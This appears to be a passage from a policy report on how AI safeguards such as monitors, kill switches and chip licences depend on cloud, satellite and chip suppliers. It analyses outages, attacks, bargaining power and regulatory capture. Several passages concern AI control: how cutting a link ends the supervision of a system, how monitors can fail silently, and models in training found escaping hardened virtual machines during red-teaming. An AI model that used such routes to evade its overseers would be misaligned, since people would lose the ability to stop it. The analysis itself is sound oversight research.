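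In February Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked Milward how Britain could reduce the risk that Washington would use its power over cloud services against it. Milward answered in part that technology is one of America's greatest exports, so cutting off an ally would make little sense. Byrne replied that the White House now favours tariffs but might suspend cloud services in future. Four months later the US government did cut its allies off from two American AI models for a few weeks. Suspending cloud services across Britain would cost American companies far more, which makes it much less likely.

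Milward also pointed to Microsoft's British data centres, a version of Azure that can run disconnected for a time, and contracts in which Microsoft promises to defend government customers in American courts. The data centres offer limited protection, since an order would go to the company's headquarters near Seattle. The promise to go to court protects customers more if Microsoft keeps the service running during the case. In June, Anthropic had less than five hours between receiving the letter and switching off the models. Microsoft and the German software company SAP have gone further for one product, a "sovereign" cloud that SAP would keep running for government clients after a foreign cut-off order, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

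European politicians called the June order a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The law professor Théodore Christakis replied that it should not be read as a deliberate act against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order followed a security report and American users lost access too. But whatever the motive, a hospital or ministry with a service built on Fable would have lost that service.

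Dependence also limits what a foreign government can do about a dangerous AI system. Milward told the MPs that Azure offers about 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 are available from data centres in Britain. Alex Sobel has proposed that Parliament give ministers the power to shut down a British data centre in an emergency. Even with that power, ministers would have to ask Microsoft or the US government to stop the other 8,000 or so services, which would keep running abroad.

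## Outages, faulty updates and attacks on shared providers

Customers of a cloud company or satellite network lose service more often by accident than because someone deliberately cut them off. An accident at a shared provider can disable several AI safeguards at once, including a main safeguard and its backup.

### What a shared provider does to a backup

Suppose two monitors watch the same AI system, and each is out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's failures come from a cloud company that both use. These shared failures take up 0.1% of the time, and each monitor's own failures take up the other 0.9%:

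both out = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

That is about nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as long as before, although neither monitor has become less reliable.

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. They usually assume it is between 1% and 10% for industrial safety equipment, based on decades of failure records. Nobody has comparable records for AI monitors, so the one-tenth figure in this example is only an assumption.

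### Four outages

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines an update to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, Computer Weekly reported in *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

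CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that was defined with 21 inputs, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update required the software to check that input, which made it read memory past the end of the list and crash Windows. An automatic checker had approved the update because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

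CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 80,000 instead of eight million. Many of the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. It took ten days to get about 99% of the Windows machines back online. The software could do this much damage because it runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where it can monitor everything. Software that monitored or licensed AI chips would probably need similarly deep access.

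Starlink's outage of 24 July 2025 lasted about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls of SpaceX blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network", according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). SpaceX did not say how many subscribers lost service, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025), but the commander of Ukraine's drone forces reported that Starlink was down along the entire front. The network could have managed without a few of its roughly 8,000 satellites, but they all depended on the same software, so even a unit's spare Starlink terminal was useless. Ukrainian crews flew some missions without video and used attack drones to scout.

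Another global Starlink outage the next month left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). Starlink had also struggled in April, without any outage, when the Navy tried to control many boats and drones at once, so a link that works for one machine may fail when many use it at once.

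An Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage on 20 October 2025 began in the company's northern Virginia region and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the program that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS runs three independent copies of this program in separate places so that the others can carry on if one fails. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB with no address, and engineers had to restore the address by hand. The outage would not have happened if AWS had run only one copy of the program.

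Customers' machines that were already running kept running, but AWS partly lost control of them. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server and checks in every few minutes. If a lease lapses, the system cannot shut down customers' machines on that server, or otherwise change their state, until it renews the lease. The leases lapsed gradually, and AWS did not restore them all until more than five and a half hours after the outage began. If a government had ordered AWS to stop a model in Virginia that night, AWS might have been unable to shut it down in the usual way while the model kept working normally.

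Renewing the leases caused a second breakdown. So many servers needed a lease at the same time that the attempts expired before the system could finish them, and the engineers had no established procedure for this. A company that issued licences for AI chips could face a similar rush after an outage. If it could sign 100 licences a second, it would need almost three hours to renew the licences for a million chips.

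Two of AWS's backups also went wrong. An automatic system that takes faulty equipment out of service removed healthy equipment, so engineers switched it off. The customer support centre moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a program that looks up their accounts returned invalid data. The designers had prepared for the program to return nothing, but not for invalid data. Some customers in other regions could not sign in for an hour and a half, and the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

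Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its outage on 18 November 2025 lasted from 11:20 to 17:06 UTC, although most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a database change put duplicate entries into a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The file then exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200 entries, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network.

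Most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare tool that had also failed. Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's public status page went down too. That page is hosted entirely on other companies' equipment, and its failure at the same time was a coincidence.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The new version failed by returning error pages, while the old one kept passing traffic but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites set to block bots would have turned away many real people. An AI monitor that failed like the old version could be more dangerous than one that stopped, because nobody would know to replace it.

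On 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it began with changes meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both send out security updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, so they have less time to test an update on a few machines first. AI monitors would have the same problem if they had to be updated to keep up with new ways of evading them.

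### Attacks on shared providers

Unlike accidents, attacks can be timed for when a safeguard matters most. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. American and European officials said the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*.

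The hackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access system, as Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes. They moved from there to the part of the network that staff use to manage customers' modems, and sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline, along with many elsewhere in Europe, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Government customers whom Viasat managed directly were unaffected.

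The modems were built to accept commands from the management system, so the hackers did not have to break into each one. A central off-switch for AI chips would carry the same risk.

In early March 2026, Iran hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and another drone landed close enough to a third data centre, in Bahrain, to damage it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

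AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites meant to fail independently. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but Iran could reach every zone in Bahrain. A second zone there failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what the region's redundancy was designed to withstand. If regulators relied on a host's records of who had trained which model, a similar attack could destroy the evidence unless someone kept a copy elsewhere.

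Using several cloud companies gives little protection if one system controls them all. The US Air Force's Cloud One platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Hackers breached the platform, and the Air Force discovered this during an upgrade in autumn 2026, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). One source said the hackers had reached the control plane, the layer administrators use to run everything else. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything, and the Air Force would not comment on the platform's security.

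The discovery itself disrupted the platform. Staff could no longer update applications already running on Cloud One, just as companies across the technology industry were disclosing a batch of serious vulnerabilities. Some users lost their administrator rights. If the platform had hosted a dangerous AI system, those users might have included the people responsible for stopping it.

### Large providers are still often the better choice

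Most customers, including most hospitals and ministries, could not run their own servers as reliably as the providers that failed, even allowing for those providers' smaller faults. Prince writes that no other Cloudflare outage in more than six years had stopped most of its core traffic. The nearly six hours lost on 18 November come to about 0.01% of that time. The AWS outage lasted about 0.17% of a year. These figures leave out smaller faults, and AWS promises public reports only on failures with broad and significant effects.

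Large providers also give customers other places to run their systems when a data center fails. Most AWS customers in the Gulf were able to restart their operations in other regions, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A bank with only a single server room would not have had that option. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case for the Navy's use of Starlink, telling Jeans that a cheap service available everywhere is worth the risk of an outage.

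The argument is persuasive for each customer separately, but it doesn't account for all of them losing service at once. Suppose 100 hospitals run an AI service on their own servers, and each is without it 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Moving to a shared provider that is out 0.1% of the time cuts each hospital's downtime by four fifths, to about nine hours. But a hospital whose own server failed could send urgent scans to a neighbour, which it can't do during a shared outage because its neighbours have lost the service too.

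How much an outage matters depends on which safeguard it interrupts. Losing the ability to stop a model for nine hours could be disastrous, but a nine-hour gap in monitoring would not hide a large training run, since 20,000 chips would perform only about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time, less than 3% of the European threshold.

A provider's good record of avoiding accidents is also weak evidence that it can withstand attacks. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders wrote that they had a "100 per cent success rate" in repelling attacks. A large provider is a more attractive target, and attacks on it also put its customers at risk. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon because it supported the American military, but the strikes also interrupted banking and payments.

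### What to do when contact is lost

Even good providers fail, so the designer of a monitored or licensed AI system has to decide what the system will do when it cannot reach its controller. It can be fail-safe, meaning that it stops, which may harm the people who rely on it, or fail-operational, meaning that it keeps running without supervision. The attack on Viasat cut the remote link to 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany, which kept generating electricity under automatic control. AWS's leases are also fail-operational, since a customer's machine keeps running when the lease on its server lapses. The proposed chip licences are fail-safe, because a chip slows down or stops when its allowance runs out.

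The system usually cannot determine whether it has lost contact because of an outage, a deliberate cut like those SpaceX has made in Ukraine, or an operator who unplugged a cable to avoid being monitored. Anyone who can break the link can therefore stop a fail-safe system, which shuts down when it loses contact, or end the supervision of a fail-operational one, which keeps running.

A grace period is a compromise that keeps the system running for a fixed time after its last contact. A one-day grace period would have outlasted the Starlink, AWS and Cloudflare outages, but not the time it took to repair all the machines that CrowdStrike crashed or to replace Viasat's modems. Designers can also add a local override, which lets someone on site stop the system early or keep it running longer. The table gives plausible settings for three very different systems.

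| System | When contact is lost | Grace period | Local override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model that reads scans | Carries on and keeps a log | 30 days | Senior doctors can extend the period or stop the model |
| Frontier training run | Saves its progress and stops | 10 minutes | Staff can stop it sooner but cannot keep it running |
| Armed drone | Flies to a safe place and starts no new attack | Up to a minute, to finish an attack that a person has approved | A nearby pilot can take over by direct radio |

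The hospital model can have a long grace period because it does one job, does not change while it runs, and needs too few chips for anyone to train a powerful model on them. A longer stoppage would do more harm. If the hospital took 400 scans a day and its doctors could read 300 without the model, an outage as long as AWS's would leave about 60 scans unread, and a ten-day outage would leave 1,000.

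The main danger of continuing to use the model is that the developer may find a fault in it and be unable to withdraw it, so the hospital needs another way to be warned, even if only by telephone. The override should cover only the hospital's own chips, expire after a while and leave a record, or it would become an easy way around the licence.

A licence grace period does not help if the hospital cannot reach the model. Ukrainian hospitals rely on Starlink, according to Kyiv Independent's *Global Starlink outage affects Ukrainian soldiers on the frontlines*. During the July outage, a hospital that used Starlink to reach a model in a distant data centre would have lost access to the model for two and a half hours. It would have needed a copy on site or enough doctors to manage without the model.

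The case for stopping is clearest for a frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $40,000 an hour, so a 14-and-a-half-hour stop would cost about $580,000, less than 1% of the price of renting the chips for 90 days. Letting the run continue unwatched is riskier, because a model in training may not yet have had all its safety training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers around its own training systems. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (sealed-off simulated computers).

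Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs, is fail-safe, so when it breaks down, the work that depends on it stops. That rule already covers all of the company's frontier research, and OpenAI is extending it to other projects, 凤凰网 reports. Control Room's reliability is therefore important, and OpenAI says it built the system to keep working when other systems fail.

Frequent stops would encourage staff to disable the safeguard. Suppose a training run loses contact for a minute twice a day, and each stop delays it by half an hour. Without a grace period, the run would lose an hour a day, which would cost $3.6 million over 90 days. A ten-minute grace period would prevent nearly all of these stops and still give the system time to save its progress.

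The designer of an armed drone can treat flying and attacking separately. The flight controls have to keep working, but they can work even when the drone doesn't have permission to attack. The Navy's boats drifted for an hour without harm in a test off California, but in a war they would have been easy targets.

A one-minute grace period may give an interceptor enough time to reach an attack drone that a person has already told it to destroy. A bomber drone over a town should have less time or none, because an ambulance could arrive at the target after the pilot loses the video feed.

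A direct radio link lets a nearby pilot control a drone when the satellite service fails. After the July outage, the founder of a Ukrainian system that combines video from thousands of drone crews called for local communications that do not need the internet, Arab News reports. But an enemy can jam local radio too. Once the enemy learns that the drones break off when they lose contact, it can easily stop attacks by jamming. The army using the drones then has a reason to lengthen the grace period before they break off until it covers the whole attack.

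## Bargaining power and regulatory capture

A supplier can threaten to withdraw a working service to get a higher price or a weaker rule. How much it can get depends largely on how long the customer would need to replace the service.

### What a supplier can demand

Suppose a government relies on one company for a safety measure worth $1 billion a year to the public. Replacing the company would cost $2 billion and take three years, and the public would go without the measure in the meantime. These numbers are only an illustration:

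most the supplier can demand = replacement cost + (yearly value × years without the measure)

$2 billion + ($1 billion × 3) = $5 billion

The government is better off paying up to about $5 billion than letting the supplier withdraw. If a replacement took 18 months, the limit would fall to $3.5 billion. Some measures would take much longer to replace. The estimate Ansari cites for off-switches in chips implies five and a half to eight years before they are in wide use, which would raise the limit to between $7.5 billion and $10 billion.

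Instead of cash, a supplier might ask for a later deadline, an exemption for its own data centres, or a promise that the government will not fund a competitor.

The terms of a deal also depend on what the supplier would lose without one. If a deal saves the government $5 billion, an even split of the gains would give the supplier $2.5 billion, leaving aside the cost of providing the service. But if the supplier would also lose $4 billion in other government business without a deal, the combined gain is $9 billion. An even split is then $4.5 billion each, so the government pays only $500 million. A supplier with more than $5 billion to lose would have to make concessions to the government.

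Economists call this problem hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains how it arises. Several companies may compete for a contract, but once the buyer has spent money that is useful only with the winner, the winner no longer has competitors. The paper's best-known example is General Motors, which depended on Fisher Body for car bodies in the 1920s, although Ronald Coase and others later disputed that Fisher had exploited that dependence.

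A government that built its licensing rules around Nvidia's location software would have to rewrite those rules and retrain its auditors to change supplier. Chip licences could make switching even harder. If the chips permanently store one company's public key, nobody else can ever issue licences for them.

Companies can suffer hold-up too. Nvidia could spend heavily on a tracking system that the government wanted, and the government could then demand more. A company that expects this will invest less. Both sides can reduce the risk by fixing terms in advance, but no contract covers every situation.

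### States that command private networks

A government with legal power over an important supplier can use the supplier's position for its own ends. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) argues that networks such as banking and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to join where most others already are. A state that can give orders to a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

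One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, after members of the US Congress had also pressured it. Iran had no good alternative, because the banks it wanted to deal with were all on SWIFT.

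Cloud companies and chipmakers offer governments the same two powers. A government can use a host's records of training runs to monitor AI developers, and can exclude them by having the host suspend their accounts. Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable laws and agencies to use these powers, as well as a hub on its territory. The United States has such laws and agencies for export controls, which is why a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

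They also expect targeted states to look for ways around the hub, as China is doing with Huawei's chips. Each use of a chokepoint therefore makes later uses less effective, and a government that uses one in trade disputes may have less leverage when it needs it for AI safety.

Their account is mainly about states, and it is less helpful when the hub's owner pursues its own goals. For example, Musk reportedly ordered Starlink cut around Kherson, and no one has identified a government behind the order.

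### SpaceX's threat to retire Dragon

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk over a tax bill, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied on X that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. He took this back within hours, after another user advised him to cool off.

SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft then carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had paid Boeing to develop a second one, Starliner, so that it would not depend on SpaceX. But Starliner had such serious faults on its first crewed flight, in 2024, that NASA brought it back empty, and its two astronauts later came home in a Dragon. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia's Soyuz.

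Trump did not carry out his threat either. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Reuters had estimated that about $22 billion in contracts was at risk. The government could not easily replace SpaceX, and SpaceX had a great deal to lose, so both had good reason to back down.

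Neither man's complaint was about spaceflight, but if an AI safety measure had depended on SpaceX that afternoon, the quarrel could have put it in doubt. The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials responded by urging SpaceX's competitors to speed up their work, which would shorten the replacement time in the model.

### Lobbying over chip tracking

Companies more often use their bargaining power quietly, by advising lawmakers on what is possible. According to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, 31 lobbying firms have registered to work on the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. Interested organisations include Nvidia, Intel, AMD, TSMC, Google and two groups that campaign for AI safety.

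A count of firms is a poor measure of spending. American lobbying reports give one quarterly total for each client and list the issues lobbied on, so nobody can calculate from them what Nvidia spent on a single bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", although Legis1 takes the bill's broad support as a sign that companies have not seriously opposed it.

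Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's own staff had been much more confident. Their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

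Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral witness. The association also represents companies that may be less able to comply than Nvidia, and a feature that engineers can build may still be expensive or easy to evade. His account is still plausible, because three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require location software at many foreign data centres. Lawmakers who had heard only from the association would have underestimated what the largest supplier could do.

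The version of the bill introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification and one year to assess stronger mechanisms. The June 2026 text extends these deadlines to one year and two years. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured, the world's AI computing power would increase by more than 80% in the extra six months before newly exported chips needed any checks.

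This is not evidence that lobbying caused the delay. Agencies usually publish a draft rule and consider public comments before issuing a final one, and 180 days is very little time for that. The bill's sponsors could have concluded that agencies needed more time without hearing from any company. Drafts and emails between lobbyists and committee staff might settle the question, but Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot demand to see them.

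### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government had more bargaining power than its supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

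In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that many other companies supplied the Pentagon and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain risk label is for suppliers whose products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

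Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Hegseth's two threats rested on opposite assumptions: one that the Pentagon could do without Anthropic, the other that Anthropic was essential to national security. The truth was probably in between. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which suggests it expected a replacement to take about that long. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If both figures are roughly right, the Pentagon had the stronger bargaining position, because it could replace Anthropic within months and do it serious financial harm in the meantime.

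Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government and blocked the wider bans. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into the models it had supplied for national security systems. The company could not directly see how the military used them, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual restrictions.

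The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a supplier's influence over its own model could be a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

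Both courts started from the fact that nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do. Lin concluded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that appeals court Judge Neomi Rao also called the technology "a fundamental black box". But she and Katsas suggested that this unpredictability, combined with distrust of the supplier, could justify Hegseth's decision.

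The government has a reasonable argument that it should be in charge. Commanders need to know that their equipment will work, and most people would want elected officials rather than a software company to choose among lawful military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes this case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, and says that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty created by a supplier that makes such choices.

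That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, has a similar worry, arguing in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk.

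The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, it could discourage some safety measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, but the appeals court has treated the possibility of an unexpected shutdown as a reason to distrust a supplier. A developer could try to satisfy both by giving the military sole control of the switch on military systems. The developer would then be unable to stop a model the military was using dangerously.

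### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the second week of November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that American intelligence suspects her of being a Chinese asset. The New York Times later reported that she had been in contact with an official of China's Ministry of State Security.

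Beijing has rejected these allegations (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*). Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. Jensen Huang told Congress that he did not believe she was one and did not think he had given her confidential information.

For anyone who relies on Nvidia to carry out a safety measure, the more important question is how the company decided to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO. Its chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors in mid-November that the board did not intend to bring him back. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to do so. Trump had publicly called for this the night before and took credit for it, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

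The board said input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident that his return posed no risk to national security. But it relied on the government's judgement before the Justice Department had finished investigating Megaspeed, and before the board had finished its own inquiry.

The board was also under financial pressure to bring Huang back. Nvidia's shares rose by about 30% on the news, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 5%. Dan Ives, an investment analyst, told Nolan that the board "had no choice". A corporate governance expert instead saw a "lack of courage", according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026). Both descriptions fit a board that depended heavily on Huang.

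House members questioned Jensen Huang under oath for about 12 hours on 1 December. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". Mast said those answers, if true, showed "willful blindness" to national security (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang had revealed that the administration asked Nvidia to donate towards the White House ballroom.

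At a public Senate hearing two days later, Jensen Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Republican Senator Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena the board members. Committee chairman Tim Scott told Nvidia to preserve its records and asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (transcript published by Hendrix).

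Commerce Department officials will use Nvidia's location records in their audits. Because the president has publicly vouched for Nvidia's chief executive, they may be reluctant to report unfavorable findings about the company. The chief executive may also find it harder to refuse an improper White House request, such as one for location data on a foreign government's chips. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

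### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, even if they have done nothing wrong. Among AI suppliers, many conflicts come from investments. Cen and colleagues single out investment ties as a source of financial dependence, and warn about circular financing, in which companies inflate their market value by investing in one another.

A cloud company's shares in a developer can matter much more to it than the rent the developer pays. In the earlier example, the rent for 20,000 chips over 90 days was about $86 million. Suppose the cloud company also owns 15% of the developer, which investors value at $300 billion. If a report of a safety breach reduced that value by 10%, the cloud company's shares would lose $4.5 billion in value, more than 50 times the rent.

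Investors do not always protect the companies they invest in. Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 to the government despite its stake in Anthropic, although as a competitor it also had a reason to exaggerate the problem.

Nvidia also invests in some of its customers. If a foreign neocloud it partly owned lost track of 500 chips, Nvidia could lose both the customer and part of its investment by reporting the missing chips.

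SpaceX also develops AI, so a government order to disconnect a dangerous AI system in a remote place might require the company to cut off a competitor's system or its own. In either case, an hour's delay could have an innocent technical explanation. Outsiders could detect favouritism only by comparing the company's responses to many such orders, and there may never be enough of them.

Officials can have conflicts of interest too. *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that The New York Times found a dozen ties between Trump's family and Nvidia. These ties do not show that a relative influenced any decision, but the administration issues the licences that determine where Nvidia can sell.

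Outside auditors are supposed to make up for conflicts like these. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

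An auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it.

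The researchers randomly chose half of the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the auditors of the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

A pollution reading is much easier to repeat than an assessment of an AI company's safety controls, so the same changes might achieve less under the accord. On the other hand, vaguer standards give a friendly auditor more room to be generous. Concern for their reputations should discourage accountancy firms from the most blatant favours, but Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite having a reputation to protect.

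### How to tell capture from lobbying

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement serve the regulated firm rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that capture was normal, because an industry has much more at stake in its rules than any one member of the public does. Later researchers found that people blamed capture for almost any rule they disliked, and asked for better proof of it.

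Under the demanding standard set out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), anyone alleging capture should say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused it. Meetings, donations and jobs for former officials are not enough without evidence about the policy itself.

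Lobbying, by contrast, is an attempt to influence a decision, and it may fail or even improve the result. Regulators also need expertise that only companies have. Nvidia knows better than anyone how its firmware works, and a government that refused its advice could easily write a rule that no chip could meet. The table lists evidence that could help tell the two apart.

| What to examine | Fits lobbying or expertise | Points to capture |
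|---|---|---|
| Claims about what is feasible | Independent engineers agree | The company tells officials that a rule is impossible while privately planning how to comply |
| Changes to a draft rule | They fix a technical problem and affect all companies alike | They weaken the rule and mainly help the company that proposed them |
| Enforcement | Similar breaches bring similar penalties | One company repeatedly escapes penalties that others receive |
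| Officials' interests | Officials declare them and step aside from related decisions | Officials decide cases in which they or their families have money at stake |

The history of the Chip Security Act does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. If Foster's account is right, the industry's public claims were more pessimistic than Nvidia's private ones, but the longer deadlines help every exporter and have an ordinary explanation. The option for American companies to vouch for chips at their own foreign sites is more suspicious, because it favours them over local competitors. But it also makes sense for security, since American courts can punish a company in Seattle more easily than one in Johor. The text of a rule that serves both the public and a company is not enough to show which of them it was written for.

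Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. A law that accepted only signed replies from Nvidia's own software would appear strict about smuggling, but it would also shut out AMD and any company that wanted to sell a separate tracking device. Stigler expected established companies to seek rules that keep competitors out.

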